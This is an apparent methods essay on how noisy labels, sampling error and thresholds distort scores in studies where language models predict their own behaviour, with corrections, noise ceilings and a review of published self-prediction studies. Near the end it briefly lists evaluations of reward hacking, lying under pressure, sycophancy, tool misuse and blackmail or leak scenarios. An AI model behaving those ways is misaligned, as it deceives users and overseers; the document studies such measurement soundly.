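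Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, study the same problem in data where only one label is certain. Their example comes from molecular biology, where an experiment that detects a protein's activity is generally conclusive, but one that detects nothing may simply have failed. They also derive the effect on the AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random item from one class above a random item from the other. If a share α of the items labeled "consistent" are really variable, the observed AUC is

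(1 − α) × true AUC + α/2

Here α is 33/133, or 25 percent, so a perfect ranking gets an AUC of 0.88 instead of 1.

Recall for "variable" is accurate only if the samples miss variable items at random. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* illustrates this with a reference test that detects half of all cases and has no false positives. When a second test that detects 80 percent of cases is scored against it, the tests must miss cases independently for the score to be 80 percent. If they tend to detect the same cases, the second test appears to detect 96 percent.

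Consistency labels probably have this problem, because frequent changes in a model's answer are more likely to show up in five samples and may also be easier for the model to predict. Suppose half of the variable items have a mode share of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, and the model correctly predicts variation on 50 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second. Its true recall is 70 percent. Five samples reveal variation in 41 percent of the first group and 91 percent of the second, so the items labeled variable overrepresent the easier group, and the observed recall is 78 percent.

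A threshold rule mislabels both variable and consistent requests, but rarely at equal rates. In the invented study, the nine-in-ten rule mislabeled 38 percent of the variable requests and 9 percent of the consistent ones.

### Calibration scores

A calibration score measures how far predicted rates or stated confidence are from what happens. Sampling noise makes a perfect predictor look miscalibrated because the measured rate rarely equals the true one. If a model correctly predicts that it refuses a request 50 percent of the time, its prediction will differ from a 20-sample estimate by 9 percentage points on average. For a true rate of 95 percent, the average difference is 3.6 points.

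Taking four times as many samples only roughly halves this error, so 80 samples would still leave an average error of 4.5 points when the rate is 50 percent. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) finds a similar square-root pattern when researchers average several noisy labels per item to estimate the best score any predictor could reach.

Mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between the predicted and measured rates, also rewards exaggerated predictions. If a model refuses a request 95 percent of the time and its refusal rate is measured from ten samples, a prediction of 95 percent is off by an average of 6.0 points. A prediction of 100 percent is off by only 5.0 points, because 60 percent of ten-sample batches contain ten refusals. A model that predicts perfect consistency would therefore score better than one that predicts its true rate.

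Squared error doesn't have this flaw. For a predicted rate q, a true rate p and n samples, its expected value is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

The second term is the same for every predictor, so the true rate always gets the best expected score. Sampling error in the measured rates averages out to zero, so it doesn't bias the average signed error either. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' direct self-reports were 19 percentage points too low on average. Sampling error can't explain that bias, although it could explain part of a large absolute error.

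Researchers can also ask how confident a model is in each prediction, group the predictions by confidence, and check how many in each group are correct. Small groups, like small samples, are subject to large chance errors. If a model is rightly 50 percent confident in each of 20 predictions and researchers check each against one run, the share that are correct will differ from 50 percent by an average of 9 percentage points, making the model look miscalibrated.

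Label errors add a bias that larger groups can't remove. In the example with five samples and a unanimity rule, suppose a model predicts "variable" with 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time. The labels miss a third of the variable items, so they agree with the model only 60 percent of the time and make it look badly overconfident even though its confidence is accurate.

### Ground truth from a single run

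Some tests ask a model what it will do and compare the answer with one run. The model does best by naming its most common behavior on each item, and it is then right as often as that behavior occurs. The highest attainable accuracy is therefore the average mode share, which in the invented study is (140 × 0.95 + 60 × 0.80) / 200, or 90.5 percent.

To reach that ceiling, the model must predict its most common behavior every time. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict its behavior by internally simulating its response. If it did this by drawing one random response from its own distribution, its accuracy would equal the pairwise agreement, which is 84 percent in the invented study. A model with complete access to its own behavior could still score more than 6 points below the ceiling, because its predictions would be as random as its responses.

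The ceiling also makes it hard to compare models. Suppose one model has a mode share of 0.95 on every item and correctly predicts its usual behavior on 90 percent of them. Against single runs it scores 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 86 percent. A second model correctly predicts its usual behavior on every item but has a mode share of 0.80, so it scores only 80 percent. The first model scores higher despite its worse self-knowledge because its behavior varies less between runs.

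Human behavior poses the same problem. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) used a dataset of millions of judgments in which people saw three images and picked the odd one out. Most image sets had one judgment each, and different people agree on only about two-thirds of them. To estimate the noise ceiling, Avitan and Golan used 1,000 sets that 30 people had each judged. The majority choice of the others matched each person's choice 67.8 percent of the time.

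They then generated artificial judgments from each of 20 vision models, fitted all 20 models to each set, and checked whether the model that had produced the judgments predicted them best. It did so in fewer than 80 percent of simulations, even with millions of judgments. They attribute the failures mainly to the fitting, which made every model flexible enough to reproduce the others' judgments. Self-prediction studies that fine-tune several predictors on one model's behavior could have a similar problem, since the most accurate predictor may not be the one that works most like that model.

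### Errors shared by predictions and labels

Label errors raise a score when they occur on the same items as the predictor's mistakes. Suppose a predictor is right on 80 percent of items and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. If the errors are independent, the predictor scores 74 percent. If every wrong label falls on an item that the predictor also gets wrong, it scores 90 percent.

Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated an extreme case in which the classifier was no better than a coin toss and 30 percent of the reference labels had errors that matched the classifier's own. The classifier still got a fairly high Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure that is supposed to be high only when the classifier does well on both classes. By simple arithmetic, a predictor that is 50 percent accurate would appear 80 percent accurate if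 matching errors in 30 percent of the labels all counted as correct.

In a self-prediction test, the model and the grader may both mistake a certain kind of partial answer for a refusal. The model's wrong predictions will then match the grader's wrong labels. Such shared errors are most likely when the model grades its own responses or the grader comes from the same developer.

Shared errors also arise when researchers use the same samples to train and score a predictor. In the invented study, a predictor that memorized the measured mode share of every request would correlate perfectly with those measurements. Its correlation would be only 0.61 with the true mode shares and 0.37 with mode shares measured from a fresh set of ten samples. The perfect score would mostly reflect memorized sampling error. Saccenti and colleagues show that shared error can even turn a negative correlation positive.

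Testing on new items avoids this. Binder and colleagues trained models on six datasets and tested them on six others, and Blandfort and Pawar did not use their test data to fit any predictor. But fine-tuning a model to predict itself can change its behavior. Blandfort and Pawar found that their fine-tuned models partly described how they had behaved before fine-tuning. If researchers scored such a model against that earlier behavior, they would reward it for remembering its training data. They need to run the fine-tuned model again to test whether it can predict its current behavior.

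### Selected items and mismatched temperatures

Items that look unusually consistent in a small sample often look that way partly by chance. If researchers run them again, their measured consistency tends to fall, an effect called regression to the mean. For the same reason, the measured consistency of items that look unusually variable tends to rise.

In the invented study, the average measured mode share of the roughly 150 requests labeled "consistent" would fall from 0.96 to about 0.93 in a fresh set of ten samples. The average for the 50 labeled "variable" would rise from 0.74 to 0.84. If the researchers changed the system prompt between the two sets and the change had no effect, they might still conclude that the new prompt made variable behavior much steadier and slightly disrupted consistent behavior. To avoid this, they could use one set of samples to label the requests and another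 to measure mode share before the change.

Selection can also distort a self-prediction test. If researchers keep only requests with ten matching responses, each has a measured mode share of 1.00, but their true average is 0.94. A model that correctly predicts deviations about 6 percent of the time would then appear to underestimate its consistency.

Sampling at a different temperature from the one the question implies can reverse a result. Suppose the requests in the invented study were single-token decisions and researchers took their samples at temperature zero. Leaving aside numerical variation, the model would give its more likely response every time, and all 200 requests would be labeled "consistent". If the question implied temperature 1, a model that knew its behavior at that temperature would call 60 requests "variable" and score 70 percent, while a model that called every request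 "consistent" would score 100 percent. Taking more samples at temperature zero would make the researchers more confident in the wrong labels without correcting them.

### When a comparison keeps its sign

Two predictors can be scored against identical labels, as when researchers ask two models to predict the behavior of one of them. Items on which the predictors agree don't affect the difference in accuracy. On an item where they disagree, the correct predictor gains an average of 1 − 2eᵢ points on the other, where eᵢ is the probability that the label is wrong. With N items, the expected gap in accuracy is therefore

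[sum of (1 − 2eᵢ) where only the first is right − sum of (1 − 2eᵢ) where only the second is right] / N

The better predictor stays ahead on average if the labels are right more often than wrong and are equally noisy on the items each predictor wins. It also stays ahead if it is right wherever the two disagree and every eᵢ is below 0.5. Binder and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than a GPT-4o trained on the same facts. Random errors in the shared labels would have made that gap look smaller than it was.

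One-sided label errors can reverse the ranking of two predictors. In the earlier example of 100 consistent and 100 variable items with five samples each, a predictor that tends to answer "consistent" can score higher than a more balanced one, even when the balanced one is more accurate.

| | Tends to say "consistent" | More balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Right on consistent items | 95% | 75% |
| Right on variable items | 50% | 85% |
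| True accuracy | 72.5% | 80% |
| Observed accuracy | 72.5% | 68.5% |
| Observed balanced accuracy | 67% | 73% |

The more balanced predictor is actually 7.5 points better but appears 4 points worse. Its advantage is on the variable items, where a third of the labels are wrong, so many of its correct predictions are scored as errors.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class, preserves the correct order. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove that if α and β are the shares of wrong labels among the items with each label, the observed value is

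(1 − α − β) × true balanced accuracy + (α + β)/2

The same formula applies to the AUC. Both measures therefore rank two predictors correctly as long as α + β is below 1. Menon and colleagues also show that no other weighting of the two error rates does so for every combination of α and β. When the errors all go in one direction, the product of precision and recall for the certain label also ranks the predictors correctly.

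These guarantees hold only if every item in a class has the same chance of a wrong label, or at least if label errors are unrelated to the predictions within each class. Consistency labels are much noisier near the threshold, so a predictor that does especially well on borderline items will score too low on all of these measures.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show how much label errors that depend on the item can matter. They compared methods for detecting when a language model's answer is likely to be wrong. Random label errors would affect all the methods equally, but automatic graders make systematic mistakes on particular answers. Choosing the grading rule that most favored one method raised its share of top-three finishes from 12.5 to 50 percent.

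Errors in the labels can make a perfect predictor score lower than an imperfect one. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that a perfect classifier gets the highest accuracy on noisy labels if each class is more likely to receive its true label than any other. If error rates vary between items, this condition must hold for every item, and ten samples per item don't guarantee that. Items with a mode share between about 0.84 and 0.90 are truly variable, but the nine-in-ten rule labels them "consistent" more often than not. A predictor that used 0.84 as its threshold would therefore outscore one that correctly used 0.90.

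Label errors affect rankings somewhat less. The chance of a "consistent" label rises steadily with the mode share, so ordering the items by their true mode shares still gives the best expected AUC. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves this kind of result for a broad range of errors that depend on the item. But the result covers only the best possible ranking, and label errors can still change which of two imperfect rankings scores higher.

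Noisy labels often rank predictors in the same order as clean labels, even when nothing guarantees it. Toner and Storkey prove that uniform random noise is the only kind that keeps the most accurate predictor ranked first whatever the data and the set of predictors. Yet when they used noisy labels to decide when to stop training neural networks, the results matched or beat those from clean labels in 93 percent of settings. The method failed for decision trees, where the version that scored best on noisy labels was 18 percent less accurate than the best one. The neural network tests compared successive versions of one network, which probably made similar mistakes. Two different models predicting the same behavior may make less similar mistakes, so comparing them with noisy labels is riskier.

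Measured rates avoid most of these problems if errors in the predictions are unrelated to errors in the rates. Noise in the rates then shrinks every predictor's correlation by the same factor and adds the same amount to every predictor's expected squared error, even when some items are noisier than others. For example, Blandfort and Pawar scored answers to questions about the model itself and about AI agents in general against the same measured rates. The average correlation was 0.24 for questions about the model and 0.28 for questions about agents in general. Sampling noise lowered both correlations, but it can't explain why asking the model about itself gave no advantage.

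## Correcting and reporting the scores

Researchers can avoid much of the error that noisy labels cause by scoring predictions differently, and they can sometimes correct the rest by calculation. It makes sense to try the remedies that assume least first, in this order: scoring predicted rates against the raw counts, fitting a statistical model, correcting the correlation, and correcting the accuracy only if nothing else is possible.

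Suppose the researchers in the invented study replace their yes-or-no question by asking the model in how many of 100 fresh runs it would refuse the request. The model always names its usual behavior correctly, and its answers imply that this behavior occurs in either 95 or 80 percent of runs. The table compares these answers with ten samples of each request.

| Responses in the most common category | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
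|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 90 | 61 | 29 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Predicted at 95 percent | 68 | 40 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted at 80 percent | 22 | 21 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

As before, 140 requests have a true mode share of 0.95 and 60 have 0.80. The model is right about 112 of the first group and 45 of the second, so its true accuracy is 78.5 percent. Under the nine-in-ten rule, its predictions match only 69 percent of the labels. A predictor that predicted "consistent" for every request would match 75.5 percent, although its true accuracy is 70 percent.

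### Scoring predicted rates against the counts

If k of n responses show the usual behavior and the model predicted a rate of q, the binomial log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

k ln q + (n − k) ln(1 − q)

When eight of ten sampled responses are the usual one, a prediction of 0.80 gets a log score of −5.0 and a prediction of 0.95 gets −6.4. The log score and squared error are both *proper scoring rules*, which means that a predictor gets the best expected score by reporting the true rate. Neither needs a threshold, so no item can end up on the wrong side of one.

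| Predictions | Total log score for 200 requests |
|---|---|
| The model's answers (95 or 80 percent) | −624 |
| 90.5 percent for every request | −623 |
| The model's answers, softened to 93 and 86 percent | −611 |
| True mode shares (expected score) | −578 |

The model's predictions score no better than predicting the same value for every request, even though they contain information about which requests vary, because they are too extreme. Requests predicted at 95 percent averaged 93 percent, and those predicted at 80 percent averaged 86 percent. Adjusting the predictions to match these averages lets the score reflect that information, but a fair test would choose the adjusted values on one set of requests and score them on another.

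The log score breaks when a model predicts 0 or 100 percent, because a single contrary response then gives a score of minus infinity. Researchers can limit predictions to between 1 and 99 percent, as long as they decide this in advance, or they can use squared error. Sampling noise inflates squared error, but with at least two samples per item they can subtract the expected inflation:

(q − p̂)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

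Here p̂ is the measured rate. In the example, the correction lowers the average squared error from 0.0128 to 0.0047. The typical error of a prediction is therefore about 7 percentage points instead of 11, which matches the error computed against the true rates.

Both scores describe only the conditions behind the counts, including the wording.

### Fitting a hierarchical model

A hierarchical model estimates the items' true rates and the quality of the predictions together. A simple version treats each count as binomial with a true rate pᵢ and relates that rate to the prediction qᵢ:

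log-odds(pᵢ) = a + b × log-odds(qᵢ) + uᵢ

The intercept a measures a general tendency to predict too much or too little consistency. The slope b is below 1 if the predictions exaggerate the differences between items. The uᵢ are the differences that the predictions miss, assumed to be normally distributed with standard deviation τ. A perfect predictor has a = 0, b = 1 and τ = 0.

In the example, the two predictions are 1.56 apart in log-odds, but the measured shares of the two groups are 0.78 apart. The slope is therefore about 0.5, so the model exaggerates the differences roughly twofold. Sampling noise in the counts doesn't bias this slope toward zero, though it does bias a correlation that way. Noise in the predictions would bias the slope toward zero.

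The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, which covers a similar model of benchmark scores, describes two common ways to estimate τ. Empirical Bayes uses the single value that best explains the data, while full Bayes uses the whole range of plausible values. Full Bayes is safer with few samples per item, because the range can then be wide.

The normal distribution is the weakest assumption. The requests in the running example form two clusters instead of a bell curve, so researchers should check the fitted counts against the real ones, as with the beta-binomial model. They should also judge the predictions by a, b and τ rather than by their correlation with the model's estimates of the true rates, because the fit has already pulled those estimates toward the predictions, which would make the correlation partly circular.

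### Dividing a correlation by the reliabilities

Many studies report only a correlation. Rearranging Spearman's formula gives the correction for attenuation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(R_P × R_B)

In the example, the predicted and measured mode shares correlate at 0.30. The counts give a mean square within requests of 0.081 and a mean square between requests of 0.124, so the reliability of the measured mode shares, R_B, is 1 − 0.081/0.124, or 0.35. If the model always repeats its predictions, their reliability, R_P, is 1, and the corrected correlation is 0.30/√0.35 = 0.51. The true value is 0.52. The correction requires the reliability of the mode shares because they are the quantity being correlated. Using the refusal rates' reliability of 0.94 instead would have raised the correlation only to 0.31.

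When predictions vary, whether to include R_P depends on what the score is meant to estimate. Leaving it out estimates how well one typical answer tracks the true behavior, and including it estimates how well the average of many answers would.

When reliability is low, the correction divides by a number close to zero and gives absurd results. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, correlated two measures of how difficult images are for a classifier within each of 100 classes of about 500 images. They trained the classifier twice with different random seeds to estimate the reliabilities. The corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They also prove that whenever both estimated reliabilities are positive, the expected squared error of the correction can be infinite, even if the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate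 runs.

Their solution is to correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and to divide by upper confidence bounds instead of the estimates. In simulations with 50 units and reliabilities of 0.2, this rule made no correction 87 percent of the time. With 500 units, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. In the running example, the upper bound on the reliability is about 0.44, so the rule would give a correlation of roughly 0.46.

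Researchers can also run the calculation in the safer direction and estimate how large a given true correlation would appear after attenuation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant context changes a model's answers, running each question 20 times with the context and 20 times without it. On one benchmark, noise would shrink a true correlation of 0.30 between two models to no less than 0.22. The observed correlations were near zero, so noise alone couldn't explain them.

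The errors in two measures can be correlated. When Li and Ni took both difficulty measures from the same training run, the errors correlated at 0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimate by 0.15. Taking each measure from a different run avoids this correlation. In self-prediction, using separate contexts keeps sampling errors independent, but it doesn't remove the correlation caused by mistakes that the model and the grader share.

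Repeated runs of one wording leave out the error that comes from the choice of wording, so they can make measurements look far more reliable than they are. Li and Ni scored 15 models deterministically, so repeating a prompt always gave the same answer and would have suggested perfect reliability. When they varied the wording of the instructions and the order of the options, a single version measured question difficulty with a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model. In the earlier G study example, 30 samples of one wording had a reliability of 0.98 for that wording but 0.70 for all reasonable wordings. A true correlation of 0.80 would appear as 0.67, and dividing by √0.98 would raise it only to 0.68. Consistent grading mistakes also inflate reliability, because they recur in every run and look like real differences between items.

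*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) warns that this type of correction is biased if the data include only cases that passed an earlier screen. The warning applies to studies that keep only the requests whose responses varied in a pilot. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses such a correction and notes that it is only approximate for rank correlations.

### Inverting the accuracy formula

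If a study has only labels and yes-or-no predictions, researchers can solve the accuracy formula for the true accuracy:

A = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

The expected label error rate e in the running example is 0.173. The formula raises the model's score from 69 to 79 percent, which is close to the truth. But it also raises the always-"consistent" predictor's score from 75.5 to 89 percent, when the true score is 70 percent. The formula assumes that all labels are equally likely to be wrong, whereas the nine-in-ten rule mislabels 38 percent of variable requests and 9 percent of consistent ones.

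With separate error rates, f_v for variable items and f_c for consistent ones, researchers can correct each group of predictions:

true share variable = (share labeled "variable" − f_c) / (1 − f_v − f_c)

Of the 73 requests that the model predicted at 80 percent, 30 (41 percent) have the label "variable". The formula raises that share to 60 percent, or 44 requests. It also estimates that 15 of the other 127 requests are variable and 112 are consistent. By these estimates, the model is right on 156 of the 200 requests (44 + 112), or 78 percent. The same correction gives the always-"consistent" predictor 70 percent, which restores the right order, with the model ahead.

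Researchers usually estimate the error rates from several hundred extra runs on a random subset of items. A bad guess can give impossible results. Assuming e = 0.25 in the simpler formula, for example, would give the always-"consistent" predictor an accuracy of 101 percent. Even with exact error rates, dividing by 1 − f_v − f_c (0.54 here) nearly doubles the uncertainty in each estimated share. The method also fails if the predictor does better on items whose labels are more accurate, which is common near a threshold.

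### Three ways to compute a noise ceiling

A noise ceiling helps readers interpret a score without changing it. In the running example, the ceiling for a correlation with the measured mode shares is √0.35, or 0.59, so the model's correlation of 0.30 is about half the maximum possible. Dividing a correlation by its ceiling is the same as correcting it for noise in the measured behavior, so it fails under the same conditions.

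Forgetting the square root is a common mistake. According to *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, reliability is the largest share of variance a perfect model can explain, and most of the literature seems to confuse it with the highest correlation the model can reach. Using 0.35 as the ceiling on correlation would make the model's 0.30 look like 87 percent of the maximum.

The ceiling is the square root of the split-half reliability after the Spearman-Brown correction. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) recommend averaging over many random splits before taking the root. If the number of samples is odd, they recommend calculating the ceiling from the variances instead, as in the running example.

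A model's predictions can correlate with one half of a sample more strongly than the two halves correlate with each other, so the correlation between halves is not a ceiling. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), two halves of a human sample correlated at 0.35 on one measure, while a model's predictions correlated with a half at 0.47. This was possible because the predictions had no sampling noise of their own. If predictions do vary, the ceiling is lower. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the square root of the product of the two reliabilities as the ceiling.

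Leaving one sample out suits studies that score predictions against single runs. Researchers predict each response from the others for the same item, then average the results. For categories, they can use the majority of the other responses as the prediction, as Avitan and Golan did with human judgments. This method slightly underestimates the ceiling because the other responses are a noisy guide to the model's true behavior on the item. With ten samples per request in the running example, the correlation between one response and the average of the other nine would be 0.74, while the true ceiling for predicting single refusals is 0.77. Including the held-out response in the average would give 0.80, which is too high because the response is then used to predict itself.

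In a simulation, researchers treat a set of rates as the truth, generate artificial samples from them, and score those same rates against the samples. This works for any score, including accuracy and AUC, but the result depends on the rates they choose.

All three methods count noise that the samples share as signal. Maier and colleagues point out that this noise inflates every estimator they studied. A ceiling estimated from one wording of a request is therefore too high if the predictions are about the request in general.

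### Why simulating from the measured rates overstates reliability

Sampling noise makes the measured rates more spread out than the true rates. A simulation that starts from the measured rates treats this extra spread as real differences between items and then adds new noise.

Scale the variance of the measured rates to 1. If the true reliability is R, real differences contribute R and sampling noise contributes 1 − R. A simulation that starts from the measured rates treats the whole variance of 1 as real. It then adds fresh noise with a variance of about (1 − R)(n − 1)/n, where the last factor appears because p̂(1 − p̂) is slightly too small on average. The simulated reliability is therefore

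1 / (1 + (1 − R)(n − 1)/n)

which approaches 1/(2 − R) as the number of samples grows.

| True reliability | Simulated from measured rates | After shrinking by √R | After shrinking by R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The table assumes many samples per item. With only ten samples, the first and third values in the second column rise to 0.53 and 0.69, so a set of items with no real differences appears to have a reliability of about 0.5 and a noise ceiling of about 0.7. A rule that discards sets with a reliability below 0.5 would keep many that contain nothing to predict. Blandfort and Pawar simulate their ceilings from measured rates and don't describe any adjustment for this inflation.

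We can correct this by pulling the rates toward their average before simulating, as Brennan and Lee did for exam scores. Multiplying each rate's distance from the average by √R restores the true variance, so the simulation returns the right reliability. In the running example, √R is 0.59, so a measured mode share of 1.00 becomes 0.96 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.78. Multiplying by R instead estimates each item's rate better but makes the rates too similar as a group. *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2026) traces adjustments for this problem, called constrained Bayes, to Louis in 1984 and Ghosh in 1992.

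Brain researchers already make a similar correction. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, describe a simulation that first separates the noise variance from the variance of the true responses. *Modeling the Dynamics of Human Brain Activity with Recurrent Neural Networks* separates the two by subtraction. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues also derive a formula that gives the same ceiling without simulation. Simulation is therefore unnecessary for a correlation, since anyone who knows R well enough to shrink the rates can take its square root to get the ceiling.

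Simulation is more useful for accuracy, but shrinking is less reliable for that purpose. Shrinking matches only the mean and variance of the true rates, and *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) warns that the match can be poor when their distribution is skewed. In the running example, a perfect predictor would match 83 percent of the nine-in-ten labels. Simulating from the measured mode shares gives an estimate of 85 percent, and simulating from the shrunken shares gives 80 percent, partly because 61 requests land almost exactly on the threshold.

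### An interval for the corrected score

The corrected correlation of 0.51 needs an interval that reflects both the choice of requests and the luck of the samples. The bootstrap provides one:

1. Draw 200 requests from the 200 in the study, with replacement. Keep each request's ten responses and its prediction together.
2. Recalculate the observed correlation, the reliability and the corrected correlation.
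3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the corrected correlations.

For the data above, the interval for the corrected correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.8, compared with 0.17 to 0.44 for the uncorrected correlation. The correction moves the estimate closer to the truth but makes it less certain, partly because the reliability could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.5.

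Each request brings its own sampling error into the bootstrap, so drawing whole requests covers both sources of uncertainty. Also drawing new responses within each request would count the noise again. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) found that a simple bootstrap that resampled two factors at once counted measurement noise three times. Here it would also repeat the simulation error. The average reliability would rise from 0.35 to about 0.63, and the "corrected" correlations would center on 0.30, the uncorrected value.

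The bootstrap can't account for conditions that never varied. In Messing's safety and ideology tests, standard errors that ignored choices such as the wording and grader were 53 to 70 percent smaller than those that accounted for them. If each request has several wordings, researchers can resample whole requests, keeping each request's wordings together. If all requests share the same few templates, researchers need the variance components from a G study, because there are too few templates to resample.

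### What a report should state

Readers can interpret or recalculate a self-prediction score if the report includes:

- the model version, temperature, system prompt, token limit and dates of the runs, along with the conditions that the prediction question mentioned
- every wording, how the researchers chose them, and whether the labels are meant to cover other wordings
- the number of samples per item and wording, any stopping rule, and the count of responses in each category
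- the grader's instructions and version, its error rate on a hand-checked sample, and how often it gives the same response two different labels
- the reliability of the quantity used in the score, with an interval and a list of the sources of error it includes
- the uncorrected score, the noise ceiling and how the researchers calculated it, and any corrected score with its interval
- the score of a predictor that always gives the most common answer
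- results under at least two other thresholds

If only a lower bound on the true ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the uncorrected score to that score divided by the lower bound, capped at 1.

Other thresholds can give very different results. In the running example, applying the same threshold to the predictions and the measured mode shares gives an accuracy of 55 percent at 1.00, 69 percent at 0.90 and 90 percent at 0.80. Every prediction counts as "variable" at 1.00 and as "consistent" at 0.80, so neither of those scores measures whether the model can tell the requests apart.

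## What published self-prediction studies used as ground truth

Most self-prediction studies test whether a model knows things about itself that an outsider couldn't learn from its behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this idea the "privileged access hypothesis" and cites evidence for and against it. The ground truth in these studies ranges from a single run per prompt to exact token probabilities, so label noise threatens some of their conclusions much more than others.

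### Predicting a single response

Much of this research builds on the method of Binder and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model on about 30,000 examples of its own behavior, then fine-tuned a second model on the same examples. Both models predicted how the first would respond to new kinds of prompts. For example, the first model continues a list of animals, and both predict the second letter of its answer without writing out any reasoning. If the first model predicts better, it presumably has information about itself that the examples don't contain.

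The ground truth for accuracy was one run at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior better than Llama did, by 49.4 to 36.6 percent, so the advantage didn't simply go to the more capable model. Extra training data made little difference, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

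Label noise is a poor explanation for Llama's lead. If the two models were actually equally accurate, at least 8 percent of the labels would have to be wrong, and every one of those errors would have to mark a correct GPT-4o answer wrong and an incorrect Llama answer right. Numerical variation at temperature 0 probably changed some labels, but there is no obvious reason it would favor either predictor.

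These labels don't measure consistency, however, because temperature 0 hides how often the model would answer differently at temperature 1.

Fine-tuning can also make a model repetitive and therefore easier to predict. If it answers "cat" to most animal prompts, anyone can predict the second letter of its answers well by always guessing "a". Binder and colleagues controlled for this by dropping responses from the test set until the answers had similar entropy before and after training. They applied the control to a GPT-4o whose behavior they had changed by training it further on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent, and they still matched the new behavior more often after the test set was balanced. The control uses entropy across prompts, so it doesn't account for variation between runs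 of the same prompt.

GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent after self-prediction training. But untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and the study counted those refusals as wrong predictions, so some of the improvement may come from learning to answer instead of refusing.

The advantage also disappeared for some behaviors. When the task was to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent.

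### Calibration with 20 samples

To test calibration, Binder and colleagues sampled each of 1,000 prompts 20 times at temperature 1. They compared how often the model gave an answer with how often it predicted that answer. If a model answers "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70 percent of the time. For Llama's animal sequences, the average error fell from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7 after self-prediction training. Training a different model to make the predictions reduced the error only to 21.3.

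The 8.7 is a calibration error calculated from group averages. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers sorted the answers into bins by their measured rates, then compared the average measured rate in each bin with the average predicted rate. Most random errors cancel out in such averages, so the 8.7 isn't comparable to the sampling error of a single item, which averages 9 points for a rate of 50 percent measured from 20 samples. The similarity of the two numbers is therefore not evidence that Llama predicted itself perfectly.

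Even a perfect predictor would show some error, because the samples overstated the rates of many answers in the bins with the highest measured rates. If the true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this would add about 2.4 points. Llama was therefore probably somewhat miscalibrated, but noise can't account for the difference between 8.7 and 21.3. The result depends on the property, since Llama had no clear calibration advantage when it predicted which ethical stance it would take or whether its answer would be among a set of options.

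A model that is well calibrated in this sense makes predictions that vary from run to run in roughly the same proportions as its answers. No single prediction contains those proportions, so good calibration doesn't mean that the model can describe its own variability.

### Predicting rates in nine evaluations

Blandfort and Pawar studied broader habits, using nine evaluations. Seven covered demographic bias, misuse of tools under pressure, factual knowledge, sycophancy (giving in to pushback), reward hacking (choosing an answer that earns points over one the model believes), lying under pressure, and extreme scenarios involving blackmail or leaks. The other two measured how often an airline service agent broke company policy or transferred the customer to a human. They tested six small or mid-size models, and three frontier models both with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 model entries.

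Each evaluation has several conditions, such as academic subjects in the sycophancy test, and each condition has a measured rate. The number of samples varied widely:

- 8 episodes per task for the airline agent
- 20 runs per scenario for blackmail and leaks
- 20 questions per subject for knowledge and sycophancy
- 60 questions per subject for reward hacking

The sycophancy rates often depend on fewer than 20 responses, because they only count questions the model first answered correctly. The models made their predictions at temperature 0, while each evaluation measured behavior under its own settings, including a temperature of 0.7 for the airline agent.

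The main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, averaged over models and evaluations. The last column gives the median after dividing by the noise ceiling.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation | Median share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, given a description | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given a description | 0.16 | 0.16 |
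| Model's answer about itself, given the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.36 |
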